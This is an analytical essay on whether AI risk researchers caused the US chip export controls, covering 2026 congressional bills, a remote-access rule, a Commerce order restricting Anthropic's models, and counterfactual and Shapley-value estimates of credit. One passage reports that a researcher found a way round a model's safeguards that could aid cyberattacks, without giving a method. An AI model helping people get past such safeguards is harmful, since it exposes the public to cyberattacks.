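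Anthropic wanted the government to keep the controls, but it had a poor relationship with the White House. Nvidia's success therefore shows how much depended on access to the president, not that the case for the controls had weakened. Access also mattered in 2022, when Sullivan's support gave a few specialists the freedom to develop their plan.

In 2025 Nvidia also led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. A weaker version of his idea survives in the H200 policy, which requires sellers to show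 that exports will not delay American orders.

### Congress wanted more than the White House

By December 2026 Congress was close to passing three other bills on chips.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress more oversight of licences |
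| Chip Security Act | Representatives Bill Huizenga (Republican) and Bill Foster (Democrat) | Require a way to track the location or stock of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Senator Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then extend US controls to their companies |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). That version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, giving Congress time to block them by resolution.

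The bills gained momentum in November. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that Ricketts cited Megaspeed when he called for the Match Act, and that Banks and Warren cited the Nvidia scandal. The administration had not endorsed any of the bills, though the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act.

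On 3 December the sponsors got the last committee chairman they needed to agree to put all three bills in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but they have passed one every year for half a century. A Brookings analyst argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would find it hard to veto because he wants the military spending.

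The sponsors' reasons were smuggling, espionage and competition with China, so the bills are further evidence that a strict policy can win support without arguments about AI catastrophe. Khan had worked for the House committee on China and the Horizon Institute had placed fellows in congressional offices, so Congress is not a completely independent comparison, but a handful of staff can't explain a vote of 42 to 2.

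The Chip Security Act is the closest of the three to an idea from AI governance research. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested a database of the world's computing hardware, and location tracking would supply some of the same information. But the wish to stop smuggling was reason enough for legislators to ask for tracking. The technology is fairly crude. Tang and Tran report that early versions could locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, which might show that it had left Malaysia for China but would be ambiguous near a border. Nvidia and other chip companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in the week of the December hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

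Congress had imposed a sweeping export control after an earlier scandal. In 1998, reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets led legislators to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. They too used the annual defence bill. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the measure called it a mistake because foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts. Nobody could attribute the satellite rule to AI risk researchers, so Congress didn't need them to respond to a scandal about China with a broad control.

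He warned that the new bills would have the same effect on chips, and pointed out that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Khan had the same worry in 2021. But China was turning away H200s that Washington had approved for sale, so American controls can't be the only reason for Huawei's growth.

### A stricter rule without the old team

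The remote access rule of November 2026 tightened the controls after nearly everyone who had designed them had left. The Treasury, which had objected most to strict chip controls in 2022, helped write the new rule. Departments' positions evidently change with their leaders and with events, so the Treasury's opposition in 2022 is an imperfect guide to what it would have accepted a few years later.

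The rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of computing power on BIS's processing score, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). An A100 scores 4,992, so about 2,400 would reach the limit. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, those chips would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller amounts of computing than the thresholds in Biden's order. A limit this low makes much more sense as a way to deny China computing power than as a way to find the few models that might be dangerous.

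BIS presented the rule as a continuation of Biden's policy. It said its October 2023 rule had already prohibited this kind of rental, a claim that *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) treats with open disbelief.

The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. If it had cared only about a trade deal, it would probably have waited. But it may have wanted something new to bargain with, since it had imposed the 2025 control on design software and then traded it away within weeks.

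### An export control on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. His letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* in The Straits Times, which relied on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

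Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials that a researcher at his company had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which might help people carry out cyberattacks (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

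Biden's Diffusion Rule had restricted exports of model weights, but Lutnick's letter also covered people who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export law novel. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export.

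Chris McGuire thought the letter was part of a wider change, and told ChinaTalk that the release of Mythos had caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy" (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on the release of advanced models. Another developer then showed the government its new models in advance and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group.

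So less than 18 months after revoking Biden's reporting requirements, the administration was asking to see models before their release. This gives some indication of what might have happened without the researchers' proposals. Federal oversight of models would probably have come anyway, but only once a model had frightened officials, about two and a half years after Biden's order. It might also have taken a different form, since Lutnick used no compute threshold and instead named one company and two products, much as BIS had named Chinese buyers before 2022.

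The comparison is imperfect because officials in 2026 had heard warnings about dangerous models for years, so they could recognise the problem faster. The administration's dislike of Anthropic may also explain why it acted so harshly. McGuire wondered whether OpenAI or Google would ever have received such a letter.

McGuire also gave a reason for the chip controls that is closer to the safety community's concerns than the ones he usually gives. He said that regulating AI well takes time, and that a country can take that time only if it is far ahead of its rivals. He called this "one of the key underlying points of all the controls". If officials had this in mind in 2022, AI safety was a larger part of their motive than most of their accounts suggest. But he said it in a week when a badly planned regulation was in the news, and he may have been attributing to the earlier policy a reason that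 occurred to him only later.

### Japan and the Netherlands

As far as the public accounts show, Japan and the Netherlands adopted equipment controls without a similar group of AI specialists pushing for them at home. Officials in both countries were reluctant at first, but the talks sped up after the United States acted alone in October 2022, and both governments had agreed to follow by the end of January 2023. Gina Raimondo later pressed them to go further. One person who knew about the negotiations told The Wire China that she was willing to threaten them.

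Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said that Japan mainly wanted to stop China from developing AI for military use. But he added that Japan was plainly following the United States, and that its government could accept losing sales in China more easily than a conflict with Washington. If the researchers influenced the American decision, they also indirectly influenced the Japanese and Dutch ones. As with the copied compute thresholds, though, that wouldn't show that their arguments had persuaded anyone new.

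The allies' controls also outlasted the Biden administration, and American pressure explains this at least as well as conviction does. An official who worked for both presidents said the Trump administration has been more forceful than Biden's in demanding that allies match US rules. Neither ally went as far as the US wanted, for instance on whether their engineers could service machines in China. ASML still expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, compared with 15 percent in the figures Khan used in 2021. The sponsors of the Match Act apparently don't expect the two governments to close the gap with US rules on their own.

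## Published verdicts on how much the researchers mattered

Writers who have judged the researchers' role in the 2022 controls often have different parts of the controls in mind. Those who credit or blame CSET point mostly to its work on chipmaking equipment, which the United States would probably have restricted anyway. Those who think rivalry with China was enough to produce the controls can explain the equipment restrictions well, but have much more trouble explaining the ban on AI chips.

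### Did CSET direct the controls?

Jacob Davis made one of the boldest claims when he argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that public documents showed that "longtermists" were key players in Biden's decision to impose the chip controls (*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, 2023). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many of its supporters work on AI risk. Davis acknowledged that many commentators credited protectionists and critics of China instead. In a later Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, he wrote that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

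Davis reasoned that people connected with CSET and NSCAI had asked for export controls before the administration adopted them, and that some then took White House jobs where they could shape the rule. He also thought BIS's language about weapons and surveillance could easily have come from a CSET paper.

The first of these premises is true, but much of his evidence concerns chipmaking equipment. He quoted Matheny, who advised the House Budget Committee in September 2020 to work with other countries to control the machines needed for advanced chips. He also cited Khan and Flynn, whose advice would have let most civilian chip sales continue.

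The White House jobs gave former CSET staff a chance to shape the rule, and officials' own accounts support the view that they played a large role. But Davis also counted Kevin Wolf, who joined CSET in February 2022, among the advocates who emerged from CSET. Wolf had already run the US export control system from 2010 to 2017 (Farrell and Newman, 2023, *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*), so his support for export controls is poor evidence of CSET's influence.

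The similarity in language is weak evidence of the researchers' influence, because BIS had already cited nuclear weapons when it listed Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, four years before CSET opened.

Davis also quoted NSCAI's recommendation that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. He dated it to 2019, although the commission published its final report in 2021. The recommendation resembles the policy that Sullivan abandoned in September 2022. NSCAI may have helped persuade officials to restrict chips, but the White House went further than it recommended.

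NSCAI's place among the AI risk researchers is also doubtful. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing Davis's first article in *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, disagreed about whether the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a longtermist. One member pointed to his recent warnings about existential risk from AI. Another thought Schmidt saw AI much like the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should develop before its competitors. If the second member was right, NSCAI was a largely separate source of support for the controls, and Davis credited the movement with work it did not do.

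A participant in the same discussion rejected most of what Davis wrote about the controls' economic effects but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor. The concession is useful because it comes from a critic of the article, but the participant gave no evidence for it.

### What CSET's head claimed

Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and later became its interim executive director, discussed its influence on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that CSET was one of the groups whose analysis had led to the controls. Toner did not dispute this, but said that CSET's research had "really focused" on chipmaking equipment. She said that CSET had identified the chokepoints in 2019 and that the government had since controlled them.

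Toner thought the case for restricting chipmaking equipment was straightforward, for much the same reasons as Khan and Flynn. She thought restricting the chips themselves involved more trade-offs, and regretted that the argument over chips had drawn attention away from enforcing the equipment controls.

By 2025 the chip ban was more controversial than the equipment controls, so Toner had a reason to distance CSET from it. But Khan and Flynn had drawn the same distinction between chips and equipment in 2020, so she did not invent it afterwards. In his summary of the episode, Wiblin wrote that CSET was "influential in the analysis that led to export controls" on certain kinds of chip technology. That description is fair for the equipment controls, but those are also the controls the government was most likely to adopt without CSET.

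Toner's comments on motive give more support to the view that AI specialists were responsible for the chip ban. She said the military and human rights explanations did not fit a ban on large data-centre chips well, since drones use much smaller chips and facial recognition does not need huge clusters. She thought the explanation that made sense was preventing China from building very advanced AI. Chhabra has said something similar about the official reasons, but he worked on the policy, whereas Toner was inferring its purpose from outside.

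### Did the idea come from AI safety circles?

Paul Triolo, another critic of the controls, credited the researchers with an idea more than a plan. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he traced the policy to two sources. One was compute governance, the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, which he said became popular among people working on AI alignment. The other was the spread of chokepoint thinking among policymakers, especially Sullivan, members of Congress and Washington think tanks.

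For the first source, Triolo cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought Bostrom's papers had indirectly inspired some of the ideas. He wrote that general concern about misuse then turned into a focus on China in 2021 and 2022. Former CSET staff in the White House and Commerce Department, he said, drove the policy and "heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking".

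Some of the dates do not fit Triolo's account. Khan and Flynn were already proposing controls aimed at China in April 2020, before the change that Triolo described. In a speech in autumn 2022, Sullivan linked advanced computing to national security, and Triolo called that statement a key prerequisite for the controls. But the government had restricted Nvidia's sales before the speech, so Sullivan was explaining a policy that was already under way.

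The claim that safety researchers' ideas led to the chip controls is plausible but hard to test. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested monitoring hardware, which is very different from denying it to one country. Buchanan said that he learned the importance of compute from a scaling paper and GPT-3. Some of the researchers who wrote the scaling paper were concerned about AI safety, so they may have influenced him through their technical work even if he had never read a proposal for governing compute.

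Triolo's account has an advantage over Davis's because it allows for two causes. Chokepoint thinking can explain why officials wanted to restrict equipment, while beliefs about compute explain why they added AI chips. Triolo's account also fits The Wire China's report that the White House group began with equipment and extended the plan later.

Triolo believes the policy damaged American companies and made it harder to reach agreement with China on AI safety. He complained that its designers had not consulted a broader group of specialists in supply chains and Chinese politics. That complaint is stronger if a narrow circle was responsible for the policy, so he has some reason to exaggerate the circle's role.

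He also treated Anthropic as a company that took compute governance from AI safety into the contest with China. However, Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the company emphasised export controls because hardware would be America's advantage for the next several years. By then the competitive argument was enough for a company founded partly by people worried about AI risk to support the controls. We can't infer officials' motives in 2022 from this, but it shows that someone's support for the controls reveals little about their reasons.

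Others disagree about how deliberate the policy was. Farrell and Newman, whose theory of chokepoints Khan had cited, wrote in their title that the United States had "stumbled" into using chips as a weapon. A year after the rule, a contributor to ChinaTalk's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* inferred from the rule's speed and coordination that a small White House team had worked on it late into the night. The newsletter's host called the rule "premeditated".

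Each description fits a different period. The first Trump administration improvised against Huawei, while a White House group had a plan by late 2021. A small team could have produced a coordinated rule for purely military reasons, so evidence of planning is not evidence that AI safety research inspired the rule.

### Was rivalry with China enough?

The Chinese government had expected something like the controls for years. Toner said that by 2015 at the latest, it assumed the United States would eventually cut off its access to US technology. According to CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, the April 2018 export ban on ZTE convinced Chinese leaders that harsher measures were inevitable, including some of those adopted in October 2022. An American official told CSIS that China's effort to replace US technology was already "an eleven" on a scale of one to ten before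 the October 2022 controls.

These expectations support the view that rivalry would have produced further controls. But governments prepare for threats that may never materialise, so China's preparations are weaker evidence than Washington's own measures. CSIS also found that the "timing, breadth, and sophistication" of the 2022 controls surprised China. Rivalry alone could therefore have made controls likely without making this particular set likely.

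By then, American politicians stood to gain from supporting almost any measure against China. Toner said "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so they could support a policy without agreeing on its purpose. This helps explain why officials approved a chip ban without sharing its authors' beliefs about AI, but it doesn't explain why they had never proposed one.

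The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) gave a good example of the conventional case. It argued that innovating faster and staying a generation or two ahead would not be enough, because China subsidises its industries and acquires foreign technology by theft or pressure, so the United States also had to deny and delay China's access to critical technologies. This resembles Sullivan's position but does not depend on any belief about scaling. The committee published its argument 15 months after the controls, which may have influenced it, but McCaul, its chairman at the time of publication, had made many of the same complaints in 2021.

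Supporters still defend the controls on these grounds. David Feith, who briefly held Chhabra's old White House job under Trump, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*).

Gregory Allen of CSIS saw more of a break with the past, telling The Wire China in December 2023 that the controls had some antecedents but reversed decades of trade and technology policy. He said earlier governments had tried to slow China's progress, while this one tried to make China's existing chip factories less capable by cutting off spare parts.

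In the same interview, Allen predicted that a Republican administration in 2025 would not walk the policy back, because few Republican leaders wanted looser controls. He was right about equipment but wrong about the H200, which Trump's government approved for sale. That approval suggests that rivalry was not enough to sustain every part of the policy. Rivalry could still have produced the ban in 2022, under a different president, but the approval is a reason to doubt that the ban was inevitable.

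### What Open Philanthropy claims for itself

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to launch CSET, later wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples "arguably" included the controls on chips and equipment, along with companies' safety policies and the draft EU code of practice. He added that AI risk writings had influenced many of these people years earlier.

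Muehlhauser's claim is broader than one about CSET. If early writing on AI risk led someone to study chips and later join the government, the wider safety community had an effect even if no institute told that person what to do. But Muehlhauser didn't name anyone or say which parts of the controls they had changed. He was also arguing that quiet policy work had achieved more than public warnings, and a major policy success was a convenient example. He described the post as his personal view.

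Open Philanthropy itself has claimed much less. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen described grants for research, institutions and training, but did not claim credit for the chip controls. They listed California's SB 53 among work they found valuable, and said they had funded some but not all of that work. A funder that hopes to keep bipartisan support and faces well-financed opponents has good reasons not to claim credit, so its silence about the chip controls is only weak evidence that it had little to do with them.

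A passage they quoted from 2020 is better evidence. In it, Muehlhauser wrote that he did not know whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure whether speeding up AI would help. A funder with a settled plan to regulate or restrict AI would probably not have published these doubts a year after launching CSET.

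Berger and Oehlsen also wrote that democracies must keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had warned against focusing too much on technological superiority. Open Philanthropy may have moved towards the government's position after 2022, although the two statements are compatible if a country can keep its lead without neglecting safety.

An earlier self-assessment, *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, listed work that its author suspected had improved the odds of a good future with AI, whether or not concern about transformative AI had motivated the work or Open Philanthropy had funded it. Muehlhauser's later list may likewise include outcomes, such as the chip controls, that Open Philanthropy welcomed but did not cause.

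### The forum in October 2022

A few days after the US announced the controls, a member of the effective altruism movement posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, relying heavily on Allen's analysis for CSIS. The writer was surprised by how strong the rule was and how little people were discussing it. The writer asked how much the controls would slow Chinese AI, whether they would make war more likely, and whether they would harm cooperation on other global dangers such as pandemics. The writer's surprise suggests that the controls were not a shared project of effective altruists, since members should have recognised such a project.

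In the replies, one member thought that delaying Chinese AI was good but that the United States was giving up leverage it might later need to demand safety standards. Khan had valued continued chip sales for a similar reason. Another member thought the controls would encourage China to invest even more in AI. A third doubted that fear of transformative AI had even partly motivated the policy. One member named CSET as a leading think tank concerned about existential risk from AI, but nobody suggested that it had helped write the rule.

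This is fairly good evidence against a plan shared across the movement. It is much weaker evidence on whether a few officials had one, because they would have kept an unpublished rule secret. The original writer also assumed that effective altruists whose work the controls affected already knew about them. In a later discussion, members still disagreed about CSET's role. Some remembered it as correcting exaggerated fears of Chinese AI, while others saw its export-control work as a clear example of hostility towards China.

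### Putting numbers on a counterfactual effect

Words such as "directed" and "influential" don't specify how large an effect the writer has in mind, but a rough calculation can. The researchers' effect on whether a measure exists is the chance of the measure with them minus the chance without them. The examples below use invented probabilities, delays and weights to show the method.

Suppose that without the researchers there was a 90 percent chance of equipment controls by the end of 2023, and a 40 percent chance of a ban on AI chips. Both measures happened, so the simplest calculation uses 100 percent for the chance with them:

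| Measure by the end of 2023 | Chance with the researchers | Chance without them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls | 100% | 90% | 10 percentage points |
| Ban on AI chips | 100% | 40% | 60 percentage points |

By these numbers, the researchers had less effect on the measure covered by CSET's best-known proposal than on the other. Davis's claim that CSET directed the controls would be right only if both measures had been unlikely without the researchers, and the view that rivalry was enough would be right only if both had been likely without them.

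The 40 percent figure matters most. It could be the product of an 80 percent chance that ChatGPT would lead officials to consider a chip ban by the end of 2023 and a 50 percent chance that supporters of the ban would then win the argument. Commerce reportedly wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip like the A800, which is a reason to lower the second number. At 25 percent, the chance of a ban falls to 20 percent and the researchers' effect rises to 80 points. Allen suggested that ChatGPT may have made the administration more eager to slow China immediately, which is a reason to raise the second number. At 75 percent, the chance of a ban is 60 percent and the effect falls to 40 points.

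The 100 percent figure is also questionable, because the Treasury and Nvidia both opposed strict chip controls and might have blocked them. If the ban had only a 70 percent chance even with the researchers, their presence raised that chance from 40 percent, a gain of 30 points. A funder deciding in 2019 whether to support such people would have needed this smaller figure, because nobody knew then whether the ban would happen.

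These calculations ignore timing, which we can include by counting the months that each control was in force. From October 2022 to the end of 2023 is about 15 months. Suppose that without the researchers the equipment controls, if they came at all in that period, would have started six months later, and the chip ban 12 months later:

| | Equipment controls | Ban on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Months in force with the researchers | 15 | 15 |
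| Months in force if adopted later | 9 | 3 |
| Chance of adoption without the researchers | 90% | 40% |
| Average months without the researchers | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Months added by the researchers | 6.9 | 13.8 |

On the first calculation, the researchers' effect on the chip ban was six times their effect on the equipment controls. The ratio falls to two when the effect is counted in months, because that count includes their role in bringing the equipment controls forward.

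A month of a weak control also counts for less than a month of a strong one. Nvidia could sell the A800 in China for the first year of the chip ban. If each of those 12 months counts as half a month, the ban was in force for the equivalent of nine months. Subtracting the 1.2 months expected without the researchers leaves 7.8, close to the 6.9 for equipment. The figure for the ban would be lower still if the A800 made the first year almost completely ineffective.

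The result also depends on what we imagine removing. If only Khan's 2021 report had been missing, the chance of a chip ban might still have been 95 percent, which would make the report's effect 5 percentage points.

### Why the credit can add up to more than the effect

Suppose that a chip ban was certain with both the White House specialists and Sullivan's support, but had a 40 percent chance if either was missing. Nobody else would have made the case for the ban in time, and the other departments would have blocked the specialists if Sullivan had not supported them. The specialists and Sullivan then each have an effect of 60 points.

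The two figures add up to 120 points, although the chance rose by only 60. Each figure measures the effect of removing one factor while leaving the other in place, so adding them counts the same 60 points twice. If the Huawei precedent was also necessary, it gets 60 points too, and the total becomes 180.

Conversely, if security officials and AI specialists would each have secured the equipment controls without the other, both groups get zero credit, like the two neighbours who each called the fire brigade.

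Someone who wants shares that add up to the total can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Here, whichever of Sullivan and the specialists joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 60 points to the chance of a chip ban, so each averages 30 points. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it does not replace the counterfactual effect, since without the specialists the chance of a ban would still have been 60 points lower.
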